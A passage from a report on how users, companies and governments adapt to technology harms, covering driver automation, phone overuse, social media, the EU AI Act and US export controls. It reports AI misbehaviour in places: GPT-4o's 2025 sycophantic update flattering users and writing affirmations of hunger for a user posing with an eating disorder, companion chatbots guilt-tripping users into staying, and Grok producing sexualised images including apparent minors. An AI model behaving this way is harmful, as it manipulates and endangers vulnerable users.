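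The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* also found that drivers on simpler roads paid less attention to driving under partial automation after six weeks of getting used to it. A later survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, suggests that system design could help keep drivers engaged where practice doesn't. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, and drivers of cars with such systems were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. However, the survey relies on what drivers say they would do, which is weaker evidence than film of what they did.

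None of these studies measured crashes. Drivers on Autopilot got feedback within seconds and bore the consequences themselves, but the feedback was about the alarm. They got hardly any about the danger on the road. Suppose that inattention causes an accident on one trip in 10,000. After 200 inattentive trips, 98% of drivers will have had no accident, and each of them will have made 200 trips that seem to show that looking away is safe.

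### Knowing better

People can also understand a problem without changing their behavior. In Ofcom's 2026 release, 67% of online adults said they sometimes spent too long on their devices, and 40% said this happened most days.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much less people would like to use their phones. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then randomised two treatments. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour cut from their use over three weeks. They also let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which in most cases couldn't be overridden immediately.

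The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So use is partly a habit, and using an app less today makes it easier to use it less next month. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, even though they were optional. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were happy with how much they used their phones.

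Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model in which giving in to temptation today also raises tomorrow's demand. They estimate that people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. Ignorance seems to be a much smaller part of the problem, since participants who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day. But experience didn't correct this small error. Participants made it in every survey, even though the economists had reminded them of their recent use just before asking.

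The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on people who volunteered during the pandemic. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, and a limit that people had to find in their phone's settings would probably have less effect. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that short videos have since become far more popular, which may have changed the kind and amount of overuse. They also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. They estimate a modest loss from overuse, about $4.62 per person over three weeks.

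### Wanting everyone to leave

Time limits can help people who struggle with self-control, but they are less useful to someone who stays on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to leave together. The choices could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

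On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. The same users would have paid an average of $24 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram.

These answers are consistent. The average TikTok user likes a campus without TikTok best. Over four weeks, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth $24 less to her than that campus is, and being without it while the others have it is worth another $55 less, for a total of about $79. For Instagram the total is $53. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

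In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that students who didn't use the platforms would have paid even more for everyone to leave. As a check, they asked about map apps, which people don't use to keep up with their friends. Only 5% would have preferred a world without map apps, compared with 57% of all participants for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

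The share of users who are trapped is uncertain. The students' payments indicated that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users wanted the platform gone from campus, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they preferred a world without it. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have liked social media less than the rest. For Instagram, the students put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at about 45%. Still, a substantial minority of users seem to be trapped, and possibly a majority on TikTok.

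Such a trap forms as the platform grows. Early users mostly join because they like the product. Each new user then makes it a little harder to stay out, until people join who would have preferred that the platform had never existed. Slow growth gives them more time to see this coming, but they can't do anything about it individually. Telling them to switch doesn't help much either, because a good alternative may exist only for people who can move together. In an experiment on the proposed American ban of TikTok, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if all users left TikTok at once than if they left by themselves.

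### Spotting what a machine made

Practice sometimes helps people recognize newer kinds of fakes, such as AI-generated pictures, voices and text. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers and found that people's overall accuracy in telling real from fake was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 65% with training, feedback or other help.

People struggle to tell synthetic faces from real ones. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found in 2022 that people sorted the two with 48% accuracy. They then taught a new group about common flaws and gave them feedback after every face, and this group reached 59%. But it did no better on its last 64 faces than on its first 64, so the improvement seems to have come from the initial lesson and not from practice. In a 2025 study, Katie Gray and colleagues gave people five minutes of training on the typical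 errors in AI-generated faces. Among people with ordinary face-recognition skills, those without training identified only 31% of the fakes, which is worse than guessing, and those with training identified 51%.

In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 listeners caught 73% of the fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

The best evidence that experience helps people recognize AI output comes from text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to judge whether a human or an AI model had written each of 300 articles. People who rarely used such models did little better than chance. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the texts had been reworded to escape detection. The five had no special training in detection, but they had read a great deal of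 text they knew was AI-written, which gave them excellent feedback. However, five people are a tiny sample, and careful readers may be more likely to take up writing with AI.

What users learn can become outdated because the technology keeps changing. Looking for misshapen ears and teeth works until a new model draws them properly, just as ignoring the right-hand column worked until the adverts moved. All the generators in these studies are now old. Frequent users of AI models may be able to keep up, because they see each new model's output and know where it came from. But someone who gets a call from a cloned voice usually doesn't find out it was cloned unless the fraud is discovered.

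### When experience is enough

How much users learn from long exposure depends much more on the feedback they get than on the number of years. A person who asks a chatbot for computer code finds out within a minute whether it runs, and may learn more about the chatbot's weaknesses in a week than someone who asks it about history learns in a year. When feedback is rare, a slower rollout gives users more time but teaches them little more. It can even do harm, because people grow more confident with each day that nothing goes wrong.

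For learning to reduce a harm, the harm also has to fall on the person who could behave differently. People skip banner ads because it saves their own time. But a driver who looks away from the road endangers others as well, and a student who joins TikTok makes life slightly worse for students who haven't. Even users who fully understand the harm to others have little selfish reason to change, so learning won't remove that part of it.

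Finally, users need a workable alternative to act on what they learn. They can ignore a banner without giving anything up, but avoiding data collection may mean giving up the service, and leaving a platform while friends stay may mean losing touch with them. Others can provide the alternative. When Allcott and colleagues offered people an effective time limit, most kept using it for the whole experiment, having mainly lacked the tool until then.

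## Fixes by companies and engineers

A company can learn from accidents that most of its users never have. If looking away from the road causes an accident on one trip in 10,000, few drivers will find out, but a carmaker with data from a million such trips will see about 100 accidents. It can then send new software to every car. This feedback loop doesn't require users to learn anything. Some of them run into a fault, their complaints or data reach the company, engineers find the cause, and managers approve and ship a fix.

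Finding and fixing faults depends more on users than on time, but a slow rollout can still help, because a fault that takes months to develop may show up among early users before everyone has the product.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote some.

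The update reached all users by Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got past the company's tests. Developers train a chat model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to earn higher scores. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. No test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers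 said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it.

That trial was a small staged release, and its results were misleading. People enjoy flattery, so their ratings were a poor measure of whether it was good for them. Testing the update on the same few users for another week would probably have produced more good ratings. After the full release, a large number of people complained.

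The fault was also big enough to notice over a weekend. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If each had made the model a little more flattering, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to try some updates first on volunteers willing to give feedback. These changes make the same fault less likely to return, but they do less to prevent faults that nobody has thought to measure.

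### How people misused GPT-3

OpenAI had learned a similar lesson more slowly with GPT-3, a language model that it opened to selected developers in June 2020. It had worried most about influence operations, in which propagandists spread misleading content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had since stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes. People used it to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

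Some early precautions addressed the wrong risk. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long texts by hand. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

The slow start probably reduced harm, because OpenAI kept a waiting list until it was more confident it could detect misuse. But the company could count only the misuse it caught, and a propagandist has more reason to hide than someone advertising pills. So the finding that influence operations were less prominent than expected is less certain than the finding that other misuse was common.

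OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make its models behave better. It trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, and developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. The company warned that safety and profit won't always coincide. Its example was automated copywriting, which can help the person who publishes the text but worsen the information available to everyone else.

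### Locks on stolen phones

Smartphone theft was a visible harm that grew quickly. According to eWeek, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 1.6 million phones in the United States in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. Prosecutors called on manufacturers to make stolen phones unusable. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account so that a thief can't set it up again after erasing it.

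Minnesota then became the first state to require anti-theft features on smartphones, and in August 2014 California passed a stronger law that required manufacturers to turn them on by default from July 2015 (Kopytoff, 2014, *Smartphone thieves, meet California’s kill switch*). Google and Microsoft promised locks similar to Apple's after Minnesota acted, according to Fortune (2014). Apple had added its lock before any state required one, though under pressure from prosecutors.

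In the 12 months after the lock arrived, iPhone thefts fell 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts halved in London, according to officials' figures reported by Fortune (2015). California's law can't have caused those falls directly, because it hadn't taken effect. Consumer Reports (2015) estimated that US thefts also fell, to 2.1 million in 2014, but cautioned that a change in its survey method could account for some of the drop.

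Crime was falling anyway, so the lock explains only part of the drop in robberies involving Apple products. In New York, these robberies fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while all robberies fell by 10%. Robberies involving Samsung phones rose by over 40%. Thieves may have switched to phones without a lock, but more people may also have been carrying Samsung phones.

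The lock helped less in other cities. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that iPhone thefts fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose by 32% in Seattle, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?* reports that nearly two years after the lock was introduced, monthly thefts in Austin and Seattle were roughly back at their September 2013 levels. Thieves could still sell locked phones for parts, and many owners hadn't turned the lock on. The lock probably reduced theft, but by less than the officials' figures suggest.

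A fix can become less effective over time, as phone theft in London shows. Police there recorded about 27,400 phone thefts and robberies in the year to February 2015, down from about 45,800 the year before, according to figures in Mobile News. In 2024 they recorded 81,439, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The two counts may not cover exactly the same offences, but the difference is large. Thieves had acquired illicit software that let them reset locked iPhones and sell them abroad as new, 9to5Mac reports.

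Apple blocked that software in 2026 using police data. By then the police had campaigned for two and a half years and threatened to ask for legislation, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. London's phone thefts fell by 18% in the year to May 2026, but police were also arresting hundreds of thieves and raiding shops, so it isn't clear how much Apple's change contributed. By October, criminals were increasingly tricking or threatening owners into handing over their passwords.

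A phone maker loses little directly when a thief steals a phone, and the owner may even buy another. This helps explain why manufacturers needed outside pressure both times, even though they could see the problem and had engineers to work on it.

### Blocked adverts and Apple's prompt

Outsiders gave web users a way to block annoying adverts. Adblock Plus, a free browser extension, appeared in 2006. By 2015 about 198 million people used an ad blocker every month, according to an estimate by Adobe and PageFair, a company that helped publishers deal with blocking. Blocking cost publishers money even when users never complained, so in 2016 advertisers and technology companies founded the Coalition for Better Ads. It identified the formats that people disliked most, such as pop-ups and videos that play with sound. In 2018 Google's Chrome began removing all adverts from sites that kept using those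 formats.

Ad blocking also had drawbacks. Benjamin Shiller, Joel Waldfogel and Johnny Ryan found in 2018 that each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked adverts reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months, apparently because sites with less income published less. The worst advert formats became rarer, but the industry kept tracking people who didn't use a blocker.

Apple made a bigger change to tracking in April 2021, when it began requiring every app to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Since 2012 each iPhone had carried an advertising identifier that let companies recognise the same person in different apps. Users could limit its use in settings, but few did. Once apps had to ask, most people refused. Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

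The prompt didn't end tracking. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the new rules and found that they contained about as many tracking tools as before. Some apps had begun to recognise phones from a combination of their technical characteristics. But apps now needed permission to access the identifier itself, and people who had never understood a privacy policy could grant or refuse it with one tap.

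Apple could do this because it earns most of its money from devices and services, and little from tracking people across other companies' apps. It may also have benefited, because it sells adverts itself. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 over how it implemented the prompt. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies, the files that let advertisers track people across websites.

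### Scam adverts that earn money

Meta earns money from scam adverts, and its own staff have estimated how much. Reuters described the company's internal documents in November 2025, in reporting that later won a Pulitzer Prize (the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed people 15 billion adverts a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

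Meta banned advertisers only if its systems rated them at least 95% likely to be frauds. If 100 advertisers were each accurately rated 90% likely to be frauds, about 90 would be frauds, and all 100 would stay. Meta charged such advertisers higher prices, which makes scams less profitable but also earns Meta more from each scam advert that still runs. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million in six months.

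Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was part of a revenue projection and not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That fall may reflect a real improvement, or people may have stopped bothering to report, since Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. Even if the true revenue was half the projection, Meta would have earned $8 billion from these adverts in a year.

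Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more. They brought in over $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19% of this came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to documents seen by Reuters, Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, weighed in, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

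Going from 19% to 9% of $18 billion means giving up about $1.8 billion a year, minus whatever honest advertisers would pay for the freed space. The team had found effective measures within months, so lack of time doesn't explain why the banned adverts came back.

### Chatbots as companions

Companion chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner. Any harm they do tends to build up over months of private conversation, and a company that measures success by time spent in its app may count that harm as success. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye with guilt-inducing messages or enticements to stay, and that these replies could increase engagement after the goodbye up to fourteenfold.

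Deaths brought the problem to public attention. In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. Character.AI announced new protections for minors as the lawsuit became public, eight months after Setzer's death. In November 2025, 21 months after his death, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

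OpenAI took longer to address emotional reliance on ChatGPT than to address its flattery. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Two weeks after his death, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. It then withdrew the update, presumably returning to a model much like the one he had used. In May OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch checks. It introduced parental controls in September, a month after the Raine family sued, and said in October that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

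Nobody knows how many people these chatbots harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and some may have got help from it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial with 981 people. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

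Some users don't want a fix. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed GPT-4o's warmth that the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

### Which faults companies fix

How quickly a company fixes a fault depends on whether it can see the fault, whether the fault hurts the company, and whether it can fix the fault without outside help. OpenAI could see its model's flattery within days, was embarrassed by it, and controlled the model. Apple controls the iPhone's software, but it needed police data to help stop thieves from getting around the lock. The maker of a companion app can make its characters less clingy, but it may then lose users to a rival whose characters are still clingy.

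A slower rollout mostly helps a company see faults that take time to appear, and only if the company measures the right thing. It doesn't give the company a financial reason to fix a profitable fault, and it can make the fault harder to give up because the company comes to count on the income. In a 2025 document that Reuters saw, Meta's staff worried that cutting scam revenue abruptly could affect the company's business projections.

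Fines can make a fault costly, but only if they are large enough. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam adverts, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam adverts with higher legal risk. At that rate, the revenue from those adverts would cover the largest expected penalty in less than two months.

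## How long new laws take and what triggers them

When a company profits from a fault, societal adaptation depends largely on how quickly governments act. Regulatory lag is the time from the first documented harm to a binding rule, and from that rule to its enforcement. If gradual rollout helps governments, technologies that spread slowly should get rules earlier in their spread, before most people use them.

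### Seven cases

In the table below, "mass use" means the point when about half of the relevant group used a technology or came into contact with it. For political advertising and deepfakes, it means the point when the practice had become a large business. "Rule" means the first rule anywhere that clearly targeted the problem, except in the last row, which covers only the EU (China had rules on generative AI by August 2023). "Penalty" means the earliest clear case of a penalty under any law. Some dates are debatable, and obscure earlier penalties may exist.

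| Case | Mass use | First documented harm | First binding rule aimed at it | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and minors' mental health | 2006 | 2011, American paediatricians' warning | 2021, UK design code | March 2026, Meta, New Mexico |
| Online tracking | 2000 | 1996, press reports on cookies | 2003, EU cookie rule | 2012, Google, US |
| Political advertising online | 2016 | September 2017, Russian adverts on Facebook | April 2018, New York State | December 2018, Facebook and Google, Washington State |
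| Texting while driving | 2007 | September 2006, fatal crash in Utah | May 2007, Washington State | 2008, Washington State |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2023 | December 2017, fake videos of actresses | July 2019, Virginia | April 2023, New York man jailed |
| Police facial recognition | 2016 | 2018, unequal error rates | May 2019, San Francisco | February 2021, Swedish police |
| General-purpose AI in the EU | January 2023 | March 2023, ChatGPT data leak | August 2025, EU AI Act | December 2024, OpenAI, Italy |

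The date of the first documented harm is the hardest to establish, especially for social media. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, but the evidence was thin. If we count from the leak of Facebook's internal research in 2021 instead, there was almost no lag before new laws.

How fast a technology spread explains little about how soon rules followed. Text messaging took about 15 years to reach mass use in America after the first message in 1992, and police facial recognition took about as long to spread after its early use in Florida in 2001. Both got a first rule within about a year of the first documented harm. So did online political advertising, which grew quickly, with American campaigns spending about nine times as much on it in 2016 as in 2012. Social networks took perhaps four years to reach most American teenagers who were online, and the UK's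 code came 15 years after that. ChatGPT spread far faster than any of these, and EU rules for the models behind it applied within three years of its launch. The seven cases show no effect of speed, but they were hand-picked and can't rule out a modest one.

Who would lose money under a law is a better predictor of how long it takes to pass. A ban on texting while driving costs phone companies almost nothing, but a rule on tracking or on how long teenagers scroll takes revenue from some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to oppose it.

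The table also makes governments look faster than most were, because it records only the first place to act. Washington State banned texting while driving in 2007, but Missouri didn't ban it for all drivers until 2023, and Montana still had no ban in 2025.

### From the cookie to the GDPR

Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, invented the web cookie in 1994 so that websites could remember visitors. Advertising networks soon used cookies to follow people from one site to another. The *Financial Times* described the privacy problem in February 1996. A year later, the internet's standards body recommended that browsers block third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise, but the main browser makers ignored the recommendation. So by 1997, when most Americans weren't yet online, engineers had identified the harm and proposed a fix.

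The EU passed its first cookie rule in 2002, after advertisers campaigned against a stricter version under the slogan "Save our Cookies". The rule required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. In 2009 the EU changed it to require consent. In January 2014 Spain's data protection authority issued what seem to have been the first fines under the changed rule, a few thousand euros for two jewellery businesses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, defined consent more strictly and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

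The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application. The political scientist Agustín Rossi argued in 2018 that lobbying had badly weakened the draft by 2013, and that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance rescued it. Those leaks were much more about government spying than advertising. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR and the cookie rules again to reduce costs for business (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

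### Why laws come in bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy can stay the same for years and then change quickly. A legislature can debate only a few subjects seriously at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialised committees, agencies and the industries concerned, which mostly prefer small adjustments. Faster change begins when a different view of a subject spreads. Critics take the subject to a new forum, such as a court or another committee, and politicians who had ignored it find they can gain from paying attention to it. This happened with nuclear power in the United States, as people who had thought of it as cheap, modern energy came to see it as a danger. Baumgartner and Jones called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

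They later found signs of the same thing in yearly changes to US government spending. There were more tiny changes and more enormous ones than in a bell curve, and fewer in between. If legislators responded in proportion to a steady flow of news, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the shocks that can start a burst, which he called focusing events. This report uses the term triggering events, which also covers scandals and product releases. Birkland's events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event matters more when an organised group is ready to use it. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989,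 and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did more damage, but there were fewer campaigners to demand a change in policy.

If scandals trigger new laws, gradual rollout can delay the laws by delaying the scandals. Suppose that a technology causes an average of one big scandal per 100 million person-years of use. With 100 million users, the first scandal comes after one year on average. With 10 million, it comes after ten. Average total use before the scandal is the same in both cases, so the slower rollout doesn't reduce harm up to that point. It does reduce harm between the scandal and the law. If the law takes two more years, 100 million users add 200 million person-years of use in that time, while 10 million users add 20 million.

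Diffuse harm may never cause a scandal that triggers a new law, however many people use the technology. Someone then has to set off the scandal, for example by leaking documents.

### Cambridge Analytica and ChatGPT

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The EU had adopted the GDPR two years before the scandal that people often credit for it. The facts alone had little effect when *The Guardian* reported the company's use of Facebook data in December 2015. By 2018 there was also a whistleblower, and Donald Trump, whose campaign had hired the firm, was president.

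The scandal had more effect in California. Campaigners had already begun collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy, and Facebook dropped its opposition a few weeks after the story broke. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that June, partly to keep the measure off the ballot. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg for two days but passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, relying on a settlement the company had signed in 2012. The scandal led to action where somebody already had a drafted measure or a legal power to use, as Birkland would expect. Its effects also lasted a long time. A jury later found that Meta had lied willfully 26 times, including about its investigation of outside app developers after the scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury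 Finds*.

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 fits Baumgartner and Jones's account better than Birkland's, because it triggered new rules before it had done much visible harm. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so rules that come from a burst of attention can be easy to undo.

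### Sexual deepfakes before and after Grok

A Reddit user began posting fake pornographic videos of actresses in late 2017, and the journalist Samantha Cole reported on them that December. In July 2019, Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover such fakes, but most other states took longer. By September 2023, sites that use AI to undress people in photographs had 24 million visitors a month, according to the research company Graphika.

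Two events then helped bring the subject to Congress. In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey made fake nudes of their classmates, and some of the girls and their parents began to campaign. In January 2024, fakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act five months later. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it in May 2025, nearly seven and a half years after Cole's article but only 16 months after the Swift images.

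Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, so it didn't yet apply when the next scandal came. Around New Year 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the outcry. Britain's Parliament had passed a law the year before that made creating such images an offence, and the government hurried to bring it into force.

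The EU adopted a ban on undressing tools less than six months after the scandal. Legislators added it to amendments to the AI Act that were already under way to make compliance easier for businesses. The Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, and the ban applies from December (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

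This history gives some support to gradual rollout. If a tool like Grok had appeared in 2017, Britain would have had no offence ready, and few legislators anywhere would have known what a deepfake was. During the slower years, people drafted laws, developed expertise and campaigned. But many of the campaigners were victims of earlier abuse, so harm as well as time contributed to the preparation.

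### Bans on police facial recognition

In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University reported that half of American adults had their faces in databases that police could search. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software that guesses a person's sex was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. They didn't test the kind of software that identifies suspects, but their result made bias in face analysis hard to dismiss.

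In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. It acted before there was a well-known victim, which is rare. The public didn't learn until June 2020 that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match. Other places followed during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, and from July 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval.

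Then violent crime rose, and politicians began to discuss using facial recognition to catch murderers. In 2022 New Orleans allowed it again for violent crimes, and Virginia replaced its ban with conditions, including a minimum score of 98% on a federal accuracy test. The new Virginia law may well be better than the ban because it deals with errors directly, but the politics had changed much more in a year than the software had.

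### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. It did not properly cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT was released while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on these models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked that chapter, partly to protect their own AI companies.

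The Act came into force in August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties, the original core of the law, were due to apply from August 2026. But standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would need to comply, and several countries hadn't chosen their regulators. The June 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The Council approved the amendments less than five weeks before the old deadline.

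Legislators delayed only some of the rules. EUbusiness reports that they shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three, so that it ended on 2 December 2026. They also gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI systems under supervision. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that enforcement powers and transparency duties were already active by September, even though legislators had delayed the biggest deadline by 16 months.

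Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay doesn't solve this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same complaint. Companies will at least know what to do if the standards are ready by December 2027, but if they aren't, another postponement seems likely.

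By that date, nearly seven years will have passed since the proposal. In terms of the model at the start, much of the response time here is fixed, because drafting standards and hiring inspectors take years however fast AI spreads. For this part of the law, slower growth in use would help.

### Nineteen days in June

The US government showed in June 2026 that the response can also take days. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New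 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

The government could move this fast because Congress had already given it the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempted decisions made under it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments, and from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. Those steps are slow, but they let companies find out what the rule is and let outsiders find out whether officials applied it fairly.

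The government acted quickly but without clear rules. A developer can read the EU's duties for general-purpose models and plan for them years ahead, but nobody could work out from a voluntary framework which model the government would make a company withdraw, or what would allow its return. In early November, after the emergency had ended, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be a good reason to keep a test secret, since a published list of dangerous capabilities could help attackers, but secrecy also makes it hard for other companies and governments to learn from the episode. Members of Congress proposed more formal powers later in the year.

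### Social media on trial

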